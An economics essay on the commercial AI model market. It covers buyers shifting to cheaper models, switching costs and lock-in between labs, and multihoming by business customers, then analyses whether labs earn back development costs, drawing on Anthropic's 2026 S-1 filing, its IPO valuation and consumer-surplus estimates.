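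Most buyers were already using models weaker than the best one in 2025. In December, nine out of ten tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored 0.6 or less, when the best scored more than 0.7. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Buyers didn't always pay more when more was at stake. People writing text to rank well in search engines paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while people doing legal work paid 16 cents.

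The shift continued in 2026, when frontier models' share of use among Ramp's customers fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, in the weeks after large price cuts on small models. On OpenRouter, closed models still accounted for most of the spending in October but a minority of the tokens, which suggests that buyers use open models for easy work and keep paying for closed models for hard work.

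A lab left with only the hard tasks can charge more for each one, up to the limit set by the next-best model, but it needs enough of them to replace the revenue it lost. In the example, OpenAI would have to charge about $4 per task for Astra to earn the original $1,200 from the remaining 300 tasks, and some of those tasks would no longer be worth doing at that price. While chips are scarce, the loss is smaller because OpenAI can use the chips that Luna frees up to serve another customer's hard tasks. Once there are chips to spare, there may be no other customer waiting to use them.

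New releases don't necessarily take work from rivals either. Demirer and colleagues tracked the use of popular models for 20 days before and after major launches. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's models changed little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, seemed to add use without taking any from competitors. These comparisons have no control group, so something else that changed in the same weeks could explain the results. But they suggest that Anthropic mainly kept its existing customers with its better model, while Google gained new use with its cheaper one.

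## How hard it is to change supplier

Nagle and Yue found buyers paying several times more for closed models than higher-scoring open ones would have cost. Some of those buyers may have stayed because their switching costs were too high. A switching cost is whatever a customer must spend or give up to change supplier, and it can let a seller charge more than its rivals even if their products are identical.

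### A bargain, then a high price

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the research, starts with a simple case. Suppose a law firm wants 10,000 contract reviews a year for two years, and two labs offer identical models. Each review costs the lab $3 to serve, so a year's reviews cost it $30,000. Once the firm has set up with one lab, switching to the other would cost the firm $20,000.

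In the second year the firm's lab can charge just under $50,000, because the other lab would lose money charging less than $30,000 and the firm would also have to pay the $20,000 switching cost. Both labs know this in the first year, so they compete for the contract until the price drops to $10,000. Over the two years the firm pays $60,000, which is what the reviews cost to serve. The switching cost changes when the firm pays but not the total, so neither lab profits from it.

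Lock-in raises profits when competition for the new customer is weaker than this. If only one lab had a good enough model in the first year, it could charge the full $30,000 then and $50,000 later, and keep $20,000. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives two broader reasons. A seller that loses a new customer can still expect to earn something in later years, so it won't give up all the later profit to win that customer. And buyers who know they will be stuck pay attention to future prices, so a price cut today attracts fewer of them. Most theoretical models therefore find that switching costs raise profits. The limited laboratory evidence agrees, but Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets.

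Switching costs also affect who can enter a market. Suppose a lab has 90 customers like the law firm and must charge everyone the same price. At just under $50,000 it earns about $1.8 million above cost. To compete with a rival selling at cost for ten new customers, it would have to cut everyone's price to cost and lose that $1.8 million, so it leaves them to the rival. A newcomer can keep growing as long as new customers arrive, but winning the original 90 is much harder. New spending has slowed in the United States. According to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), AI spending by businesses that use Ramp rose 1.65% in October, or about 22% a year at that rate. The slower the market grows, the more a lab's growth depends on winning other labs' customers.

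### What ties a customer to a model

A company that buys tokens through an API writes long instructions for the model, tests them on many cases and rewrites them where the model makes mistakes. Another model makes different mistakes, so a company that switches has to repeat some of that work. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical study, predicts that switching is hardest when a product depends on one model's particular features or on a version the company has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples. Software that routes requests to different models makes switching easier. Replit needed only a few days to move its products to OpenAI's models, according to Parekh.

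Changing supplier in the middle of a task costs more because the new supplier has no processed copy, or cache, of the conversation. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the charges for identical histories sent to a DeepSeek model that had already cached them and a Qwen model that had not. Qwen's charge was 13 times DeepSeek's for a history of 10,000 tokens and 26 times for one of 200,000. The extra charge came entirely from losing the cache, since Qwen was 44–47% cheaper when neither service had a cached copy.

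The same effect is large at frontier prices. When an agent has a history of 200,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5.1, each reread costs 5 cents. Sending that history to GPT-6 Astra for the first time costs $2, or 40 times as much. Before Anthropic cut its price for cache reads in September, the ratio was ten. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that a lab may gain more from keeping such work than from passing on the savings at once. But the customer pays the extra cost only once, since the new supplier then has a cached copy too, and can avoid it by waiting until the task is finished to switch.

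Stored information is a more lasting obstacle to changing supplier. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years has a history of conversations and gets personalised answers, and Taboga notes that neither moves easily to another provider. Companies can face the same problem if they keep documents in a lab's own storage service or let its agents build up a memory there.

Agents also need access to a company's email, files and databases. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets different models use the same connections. But each product handles logins and permissions in its own way, so a company has to set these up again when it changes supplier.

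Rivals have an incentive to do the work of switching for the customer. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex includes a tool for importing a programmer's past Claude Code sessions and settings. Other agents can read Claude Code's skill files and plug-ins directly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will soon handle whole migrations, matching up data formats and testing the new connections. If so, the only lasting obstacles to switching will be information that customers can't export and the need for other people to move as well.

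Large customers also sign contracts that reward loyalty. If a company has promised to spend $10 million with a lab and leaves with $4 million unspent, it still owes that $4 million, so a rival has to offer larger savings than that. This barrier ends when the contract expires. Parekh reports that Anthropic ends a large customer's discount as soon as the customer reaches its agreed cap, while OpenAI allows time to renegotiate. Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic wouldn't renew an earlier discount unless Replit promised to spend more.

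Employees get used to their tools, so labs try to reach them early. Parekh reports that OpenAI and a venture firm that invests in it have given free credits to Atomicwork, which makes software that automates IT support, and that Atomicwork now teaches its new engineers to use Codex rather than Claude Code. The credits serve the same purpose as the bargain in the law firm example. Atomicwork still expects to spend about $2 million on Claude Code this year and almost $300,000 on Codex. Farrell and Klemperer point out that customers have to learn a product only once. Engineers who know both tools can switch freely between them, so OpenAI's credits will also make it easier for Atomicwork to leave OpenAI.

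Some people grow attached to a model's style. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who preferred GPT-4o's warmer style protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. No rival could offer them the same model, because OpenAI had never published its weights. But these users were attached to GPT-4o rather than to OpenAI, which retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. A lab that releases a new model every few weeks repeatedly breaks the attachment that might keep such users from switching.

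| Tie | API buyers | Users of finished products | What loosens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests tuned to one model | Yes | Rarely | Routing software, automatic testing |
| Cached history | During a task | During a task, if they pay by use | Waiting until the task ends |
| Stored memory and documents | Only if the lab stores them | Yes | Export tools, keeping one's own copy |
| Agents' connections and permissions | Partly | Yes | MCP, import tools |
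| Promised spending | Large buyers | Large buyers | The end of the contract |
| Staff habits | Hardly | Yes | Learning a second tool |
| A model's manner | Hardly, since instructions can change it | Yes | The model's retirement |

API buyers thus have fewer ties than people who use a lab's own products, which is one reason the labs are moving into applications.

### A model of learning and openness

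*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, last revised November 2026) studies a switching cost that grows with experience. Its economic model has three companies and two periods. In the first period, an established lab sells an application builder access to its AI model without competition. In the second, a new lab offers a rival AI model.

The established lab first chooses whether to charge a high or low fee and how open to make its model. Openness here means anything public that makes the model easier to adapt, from documentation and tools to downloadable weights. The builder then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which people use more.

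The builder learns from that use, which makes the same lab's model cheaper to adapt in the second period. But it can also reuse whatever the lab has published to adapt the rival's model. If both labs charge the same in the second period, the builder stays when

learning rate × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

The learning rate measures how much each unit of use lowers the later cost of adapting the same model. It determines which of three strategies earns the established lab the most:

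- **Harvest.** The lab charges the high fee, opens its model fully to encourage use, and lets the builder leave.
- **Defend.** The lab keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that moving to the rival is more expensive.
- **Dominate.** The lab charges the low fee. The builder uses the model so much, and learns so much about it, that it stays even though the lab publishes a lot.

Putting the values from the paper's charts into its formulas gives one example of each. The builder earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness runs from 0 to 1.5.

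| Learning rate | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | First-period use | Lab's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

As learning gets stronger, the lab therefore becomes less open at first and then more open. At a learning strength of 0.10, the builder isn't worth keeping. At 0.20 it is, but it has learned so little that the lab must publish less to keep it.

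If a government requires full openness when the learning rate is 0.26, openness rises only from 1.41 to 1.5, but the builder now leaves in the second period whatever the lab charges. The lab then has no reason to charge a low fee to build up the builder's experience, so it raises its fee fivefold, and first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1. In the second period the builder moves to the rival, whose model is now easier to adapt, and use rises from 13.6 to 14.1. The combined gain of both labs, the builder and its users is about 3% lower than without the rule. Xu and colleagues call this the "openness trap".

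With these numbers, the trap appears only when the learning rate is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest rate the analysis covers. At every lower rate, the rule leaves the combined gain unchanged or increases it.

The result also depends on strong assumptions:

- The two labs' models are equally capable.
- The builder uses one model at a time and doesn't consider how today's choice will tie it down later.
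- The rival always charges the low fee.
- What the builder learns about one lab's model is useless with another's.
- Whatever makes the established lab's model easier to adapt helps the rival's just as much.

Xu and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. If part of the builder's experience carries over to the rival's model, the trap can disappear. If entering the market costs money, a rule requiring openness can help by letting in a rival that would otherwise stay out.

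The assumption that competing models are equally capable is the hardest to accept. Leading labs release new models every few weeks, and a better model can outweigh a year's experience with the old one. Many builders also use several models at once, so they gain experience with all of them. The theory fits best where a company adapts one model closely to a special task and rival models aren't clearly better at it.

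### Customers who use several suppliers

Economists call using competing suppliers at the same time multihoming. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied it with OpenRouter data from January to April 2025. In each of four popular apps, two for coding and two for chatting with fictional characters, users' tokens went to a mix of models. Use of new models also rose quickly and levelled off within a few weeks, even for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had not been known for leading models.

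Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in both coding apps, although it cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored lower on a well-known coding benchmark (60% to 73%). This is surprising if customers can switch easily. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, that users may have liked the brand, or that the coding tools may have worked better with it. Only the last of these is a switching cost. App-level data also can't show whether each user tried several models or different users stuck to different favourites.

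Ramp's data follow individual companies. In January 2026, 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. The share of all businesses paying both had doubled in a year, to 16%. Kharazian, who wrote the analysis, suggested that companies might want different models for different teams, or that they might be trying out a second supplier before choosing one, in which case the overlap would shrink. The overlap then grew from about 41% of companies that used either lab in January to 52% in April, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

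About 4% of each lab's business customers cancelled each month. At that rate, nearly 40% would leave within a year. But a company that pays two labs can move most of its work from one to the other without cancelling anything, so cancellations understate how much business is moving.

Rippling, which makes human resources software, shows how large such a shift can be. In May 2026 Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of Rippling's hundreds of engineers, and OpenAI's did 16%, according to The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity*. By late October Anthropic's share had fallen to 18% and OpenAI's had risen to 52%. Rippling's chief executive said that the company wanted to cut costs and that OpenAI was cheaper. Anthropic lost more than two-thirds of its share of the work, but a count of its customers would still have included Rippling.

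Rippling's switching costs were evidently smaller than its expected savings. But both labs released new models during those months, so price may not have been the only reason it switched. Examples like this also come from customers who benefit from switching publicly, since a company that has moved once can ask for a better discount next time.

Other evidence shows customers staying. Bratton's *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* reports that Claude Code's dominance was "proving hard to shake" even after usage-based pricing sharply raised customers' costs. Companies had moved to it in large numbers only months earlier, often from Cursor or GitHub Copilot, so Anthropic first benefited from the ease of switching that now threatens it. Parekh reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, while Rippling was moving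 its work away.

Taboga's figures for OpenRouter suggest that a lab can lose market share while keeping its customers. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI supplied 62% of tokens there in January 2026 and 23% in July, but the number of tokens they supplied nearly tripled. Most of the lost share must therefore have come from new work going to other suppliers, as Klemperer's account of entry would predict. Some buyers did leave completely, such as Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

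### Is coding typical?

Programmers are probably among the easiest customers to win over. They can run tests to check whether a new model's code works, whereas a lawyer comparing two models' contract reviews has to read both. Programmers also keep their work in ordinary files that any coding agent can read, and many enjoy trying new tools.

Coding also uses a lot of tokens, so switching can save more money. Ramp's *2026 summer spending benchmarks* (2026) describes AI as a market where "switching is cheap and loyalty is thin". It reports that the typical business that buys AI spends $11.95 per employee per month, while the top 1% spend more than $7,400. Suppose a typical company and one in the top 1% each have 200 employees and would have to spend $50,000 to move to another lab. A 30% discount would save the typical company about $8,600 a year and the heavy user more than $5 million. The typical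 company would need almost six years to recover the cost of moving, while the heavy user would need less than four days.

The best-known examples of switching come from the companies with the most to gain. Those companies also account for much of the labs' revenue, so they matter even though there are few of them. But their behaviour is weak evidence of what a typical office would do.

Outside coding, the strongest ties may be to Google's and Microsoft's office software, which both companies bundle with AI. Ramp thinks its figures probably undercount Google because of this bundling. Banks, hospitals and governments also need a supplier that accepts legal liability and documents how it handles data. Taboga argues that such customers care more about these guarantees than about small differences in ability. This preference protects the leading labs more from downloaded models than from one another,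 since several of the labs can offer similar guarantees.

Neither Fradkin's data nor Ramp's cover ChatGPT's ordinary users. These users have less reason to switch, because they have years of stored conversations and no purchasing department looking for a discount. But most of them pay nothing, so a lab needs another way to profit from their loyalty.

### Rules to make moving easier

Farrell and Klemperer favour policies that encourage compatibility, because companies probably make their products incompatible too often. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that other companies' blades wouldn't fit.

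Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain took a similar view in a July 2024 joint statement on generative AI. One of its principles was interoperability, meaning that different companies' products should work together. The authorities said they would look closely at any claim that interoperability must come at the expense of privacy or security. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had discussed switching costs and portability in a technical report that April, but neither document obliges labs to do anything.

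EU data protection law lets people take personal data they gave to one service and move it to another. This right should cover what a user has typed into a chatbot, but probably not what the chatbot has inferred about the user, which may be more useful. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud and online software companies to help customers leave with their data.

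Portability may save buyers less than it seems to. If a rule reduced the law firm's switching cost from $20,000 to $5,000, its lab could charge only $35,000 in the second year instead of $50,000. But the labs would also raise their first-year price from $10,000 to $25,000, so the firm would still pay $60,000 in total. The rule would save it money only if the labs hadn't competed hard for its business at the start. Even without saving money, the firm would benefit from being able to move when a better model came out. Xu and colleagues see reason to study measures that help builders reuse their experience, but they don't claim that any particular rule would work.

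Other proposals rely on open-weight models. In July 2026 a group of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in a public letter that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. A company that holds the weights can go on using a model after its maker raises prices or drops it. Changing to another model can still be hard, because the company's prompts and tests may suit only the one it already uses.

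Where the customer's information is stored may matter more. OpenAI was able to build its Codex importer because Claude Code saves its sessions on the programmer's computer. If a lab kept those sessions only on its own servers, a rival would need either the lab's help to import them or a law that gave customers the right to take them along. The same would be true of the memory an agent had built up over years of work at a company.

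## Whether a lab earns back what its models cost

A lab needs its lead and its loyal customers to bring in more than the model cost to develop. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say that each of their models earns enough to cover its own development, and that their companies lose money overall only because they are already paying to develop a bigger one.

### A profit on each model, a loss every year

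Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes an example of Amodei's in which each model earns twice what it cost to train. Suppose a lab develops each model in one year and sells it in the next, and each model costs 2.4 times as much as the last, the growth rate Epoch AI estimated for frontier training. The second column below shows what the lab earns above the cost of running its current model.

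| Year | Earned from last year's model | Spent on next year's model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | $1.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 2 | $2.0 billion | $2.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 3 | $4.8 billion | $5.8 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 4 | $11.5 billion | $13.8 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| 5, if the budget stops growing | $27.6 billion | $13.8 billion | +$13.8 billion |

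Every model brings in twice what it cost, yet the lab loses money four years in a row. American accounting rules contribute to these losses because they generally count research as a cost when the company spends the money. An airline, by contrast, spreads the price of a plane over the years it flies the plane. If the lab could count each model's cost in the year it sold the model, its fourth year would show a profit of $5.8 billion.

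A model returns m dollars for each dollar spent developing it, and the development cost grows by a factor of g each year. A lab makes money in a given year only if m is greater than g. Here m is 2 and g is 2.4, so the lab loses money until it stops raising its budget.

The fifth-year profit depends on the fourth model selling as well as the others did. Dubach notes that a disappointing improvement could keep a lab from ever recovering a large investment. If the fourth model sells nothing, the lab loses $13.8 billion on it, more than the $9.2 billion the first three made in combined profit.

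### What two more months are worth

The return on a model depends on how long it stays ahead of its rivals. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until rivals match it. It then earns $0.1 billion a month for eight months before the lab retires it.

With a four-month lead, the model returns $4.8 billion, so the lab loses $0.2 billion. With a six-month lead, it returns $6.8 billion, a profit of $1.8 billion. The lab breaks even at 4.2 months, near the bottom of the four-to-eight-month range in most estimates of how long copying takes. To double its money, as in Amodei's example, it would need a 9.2-month lead, unless the market grew enough for the model to earn more each month.

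Another leading lab can end the lead sooner than a copier can. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5 within three months, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). In the example, a three-month lead would leave the lab $1.2 billion short.

### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

In an analysis published in January 2026 and revised in March, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to work out whether OpenAI earned back what its models cost. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue or costs for each model, so they treated everything it sold between the releases of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December as one bundle. They estimated the bundle's revenue and costs from press reports and OpenAI's own statements.

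OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth, the bundle brought in about $6 billion. Running the models cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion, or 30% of revenue. Staff cost another $1 billion or so, marketing $0.5 billion, and legal and office expenses $0.2 billion. That left roughly nothing before OpenAI paid Microsoft its share of revenue.

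The development cost is harder to estimate. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, more than half of it on computing. They assumed that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, on 16 April. Spending was growing during the year, so they assigned 35% of the annual total, about $5 billion, to the period between the o3 and GPT-5 releases. By this estimate, the GPT-5 bundle earned back about two-fifths of its development cost.

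They acknowledge that the starting date is a judgment call. Earlier models such as o1 probably helped OpenAI build GPT-5, which would raise GPT-5's true cost, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help later models, which would lower it. When they also included GPT-5.2, the larger bundle had earned about $4 billion in gross profit by February 2026, against more than $7 billion of development spending, and might have broken even with three more months of sales.

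Some of the shortfall comes from ChatGPT's free users, who took up 40–50% of the computing OpenAI used to answer requests. If OpenAI had served only paying customers, and they had spent just as much, the bundle's gross profit would have been about $4 billion, still less than $5 billion. But OpenAI finds many of its paying customers among its free users, so dropping free users would have reduced its revenue.

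OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year, and a lab growing that fast can also recover its money from later sales. At that rate and with the same gross margin, OpenAI would earn $5 billion of gross profit in a four-month period about ten months after the GPT-5 bundle's. Whether that profit counts as a return on the research behind GPT-5 depends on whether the research was still helping OpenAI sell models in late 2026. If it was, the spending looks like an investment that takes over a year to pay off, but if rivals had caught up by then, OpenAI would have had to pay for new research to earn that money.

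### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. A week later it added its third-quarter results. The filings are much better evidence than press reports, although the interim figures are unaudited and cover the whole company, not individual models.

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Sacra's figures imply that about $72 billion of that loss came from the rising value of notes that convert into shares and similar instruments, which Anthropic had issued to raise money, rather than from selling or training models. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a note that converts into ten shares, and the share price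 then rises from $10 to $25. The company owes something worth $250, so it books a loss of $150 even though it has paid out nothing. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, so the amount it owed on paper rose sharply.

The same thing happened in the third quarter, when Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion. In *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, Rubio-Licht (2026) blames the loss largely on computing costs, but non-cash charges made up $21.9 billion, or 94%, of it.

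The operating result, a loss of $0.7 billion for the first half, excludes these charges. Anthropic's adjusted figure, a profit of $1.62 billion, also excludes staff pay in shares, non-cash charitable donations and legal settlements. A donation programme may not cost as much every year, but a company that stopped paying its researchers in shares would have to offer them more cash. The business's true profitability therefore lies between the two figures.

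| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

The first-quarter results and the second-quarter computing bill are calculated from the totals that Rijo and Sacra give. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, and about 68 cents by the third quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, it covered the cost of serving its customers, training its next models and paying its staff, and had $974 million left over. That is strong evidence that a lab can pay for its models out of sales.

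The improvement then partly reversed. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, but computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic attributed the reversal to $5.0 billion of spending on short-term computing, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. If the short-term computing had cost half as much, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion.

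In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a much better third quarter than Anthropic reported. Without the donation charge, the company would have made about $1.4 billion, so the forecast was less wrong about the business than the reported loss suggests. The adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Press reports before the amendment had put the margin at 11%, on revenue of $16.8 billion.

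### Why $1.72 is not a gross margin

Anthropic's $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing would mean a gross margin of 42% if all of that computing went to answering customers' requests. But some of it goes to research and training. If half of the third-quarter computing bill went to serving customers, the margin would be 71%, and if four-fifths did, it would be 53%. These margins would be lower after other direct costs, such as customer support and any fees to the cloud marketplaces that, according to Lorica, handled 48% of first-half revenue.

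Anthropic's 2025 figures show how much the two measures can differ. Epoch AI, using reports by The Information, puts the company's revenue at $4.5 billion, its training costs at $4.1 billion and its gross margin at 40%, which implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Despite its positive gross margin, Anthropic therefore took in only 66 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.

Anthropic has reportedly claimed a 75% gross margin on its existing models. If that margin held across all its third-quarter sales, the company spent about $4.2 billion of the $9.9 billion on serving customers and the rest on research, training and other uses. A lab could raise its profit quickly by cutting spending on research and training, but the gain would last only as long as customers kept buying models it had stopped improving.

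### $895 billion of promised computing

Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. It expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030 and most of the rest by 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total comes with termination rights or depends on unmet conditions, such as a partner finding finance or a regulator giving approval, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. The remaining $682 billion or so has no such rights or conditions.

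At the end of September, customers were under contract to provide Anthropic with another $13.8 billion of revenue, about $1 for every $65 it had promised its suppliers. Customers paying by use provided 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and many can cut their spending at any time. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this could put heavy pressure on margins if demand slows.

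Anthropic's payments over the next year look manageable. It must pay $69.8 billion of the total by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If its other costs stay at their third-quarter level, excluding the donation charge, it would need about $92 billion of revenue to break even, 36% above its third-quarter rate. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and Sacra estimates that it had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October.

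Suppose revenue stays at its third-quarter level and costs other than computing don't change. Anthropic would fall about $25 billion short in the first year. The computing it has promised to buy would then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, and the shortfall would grow to about $71 billion a year. At the end of September, before its share sale, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would last less than three years, or less than two if revenue fell by half. Anthropic could rent out chips it no longer needed, but if demand for its models fell, there might also be a glut of chips, and they would rent for little.

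These estimates probably understate what the company will spend. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing than it has promised to buy.

### OpenAI and the Chinese labs

OpenAI has reportedly put off its share sale until 2027, and there is no comparable filing for 2026. VKTR, a business technology site, puts OpenAI's 2025 loss at $38 billion. Part of that loss came from restructuring charges, but even without them OpenAI spent nearly $3 for every $1 it took in. Anthropic spent about $2.16 per dollar of revenue that year, by Epoch AI's figures, and $1.03 in the third quarter of 2026.

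The difference comes partly from their customers. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, while most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. OpenAI has begun showing ads to some of these nonpaying users, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that ads could bring in $2–15 billion a year without any new users. Even $15 billion would only have matched OpenAI's 2025 research budget. Yicai reports that OpenAI has lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it is seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

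Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that publish open-weight models, were losing several times their revenue when they went public in early 2026. They are tiny next to the American labs, and small, fast-growing companies often lose money, so we can't infer much from these losses about how they will do at a larger size. But the losses do suggest that developing a model cheaply is not enough to make a profit. A follower sells at lower prices than the leader, and its lead over other open-weight models may be even shorter than the leader's, as Zhipu found when Kimi K3 came out.

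### What the share price expects

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most ever (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed just above $97, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

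Investors were paying for future profits. If they eventually value Anthropic at 25 times its yearly profit, a common multiple for a successful large company, it will need a yearly profit of $70 billion to be worth $1.75 trillion. At a net margin of 20%, it would need $350 billion in revenue, about five times its third-quarter rate. At the 5% margin that Narayanan and Kapur considered for a commodity business, it would need $1.4 trillion in revenue.

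Buyers need not think any of this is likely. A one-in-four chance of a company worth $7 trillion, and otherwise nothing, is also worth $1.75 trillion on average. The price therefore shows that investors take very large profits seriously, but not that they think them probable, and it is not evidence that today's models pay for themselves. It makes the next models easier to finance, because a highly valued company can raise a lot of money by selling a small part of itself.

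### Early growth, or a race without an end

Some investors see the labs' losses as the normal cost of building a large business. Sevilla and colleagues compare the labs with Uber, which lost money for 14 years and ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year in 2023. Anthropic's record fits this account well. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, after a net outflow of $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion, so all its models up to then had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money. Cash flow makes a company that pays its staff partly in shares look better off, but the gap between $10 billion and the headline loss is very large.

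The second quarter is the best evidence for this view. Anthropic's computing bill grew by about 64% in three months, but the company still made an operating profit. By the earlier formula, its models must have been earning much more than they cost, because sales of the current models were paying for a much larger budget for the next ones.

Others think a lab has to reinvest whatever it earns to keep up with its competitors. Models that Anthropic had released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Lorica concludes that customers move quickly to newer models, so each expensive generation has to create enough new demand to justify its cost. On this view, a lab has to keep paying for research, just as a railway has to keep replacing worn track.

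The 80% figure somewhat overstates the danger. When Anthropic releases a better model at the same price, its customers switch to it, as they did from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the new model gets credit for revenue that the old one might have kept. Without a new release, Anthropic would lose only the customers who switched to a rival's model, though that could be many, since two leading labs release models every few weeks.

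Epoch AI expects the labs' annual growth to slow eventually, from tripling to doubling, then to 50% and then to 20–30%. Slower growth would help a lab whose models pay for themselves. In the $5 billion example, a model with a six-month lead returned $1.36 for each dollar spent on it, so a lab with such models would make money in any year when its budget grew by less than 36%. A model with a four-month lead returned only 96 cents, so a lab with such models would lose money however slowly its budget grew. Rising revenue would only help it find investors to cover the losses.

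A larger market could still let such a lab earn back its costs by raising what each model earns per month, provided that rivals didn't raise their own budgets to match. Sutton's theory of rising entry costs makes it doubtful that they would hold back. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, thinks Anthropic looks able to become reliably profitable, but finds that the filing doesn't show whether it can sustain the growth it needs to pay for its computing.

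Anthropic estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. The fourth quarter will be the first full quarter with September's lower Opus prices, and its results will also show whether the expensive short-term computing was a temporary problem.

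## How much of the value reaches users

A lab's accounts record what customers paid but not what they gained, which in the contract-review example was $90 of the review's $100 value. Most people use ChatGPT for free, so sales figures are a poor measure of what it is worth to them, and economists have to ask users directly.

### The price of a month without AI

Researchers usually ask how much money someone would need to go without a product for a month. Suppose a chatbot is worth $50 a month to a subscriber who pays $20 for it. By giving it up, the subscriber loses $50 of value and saves $20, so any offer above $30 is worth taking. That $30 is the subscriber's consumer surplus. A free user who values the chatbot at $50 would need the full $50.

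Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford used this method to estimate that Americans gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024. They multiplied 82 million users by an average of $98 a month for 12 months. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their Wall Street Journal article, which compared the $97 billion with roughly $7 billion of US revenue at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. By those figures, users got about 93% of the two combined. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) points out that the gain was only about 0.33% of American GDP.

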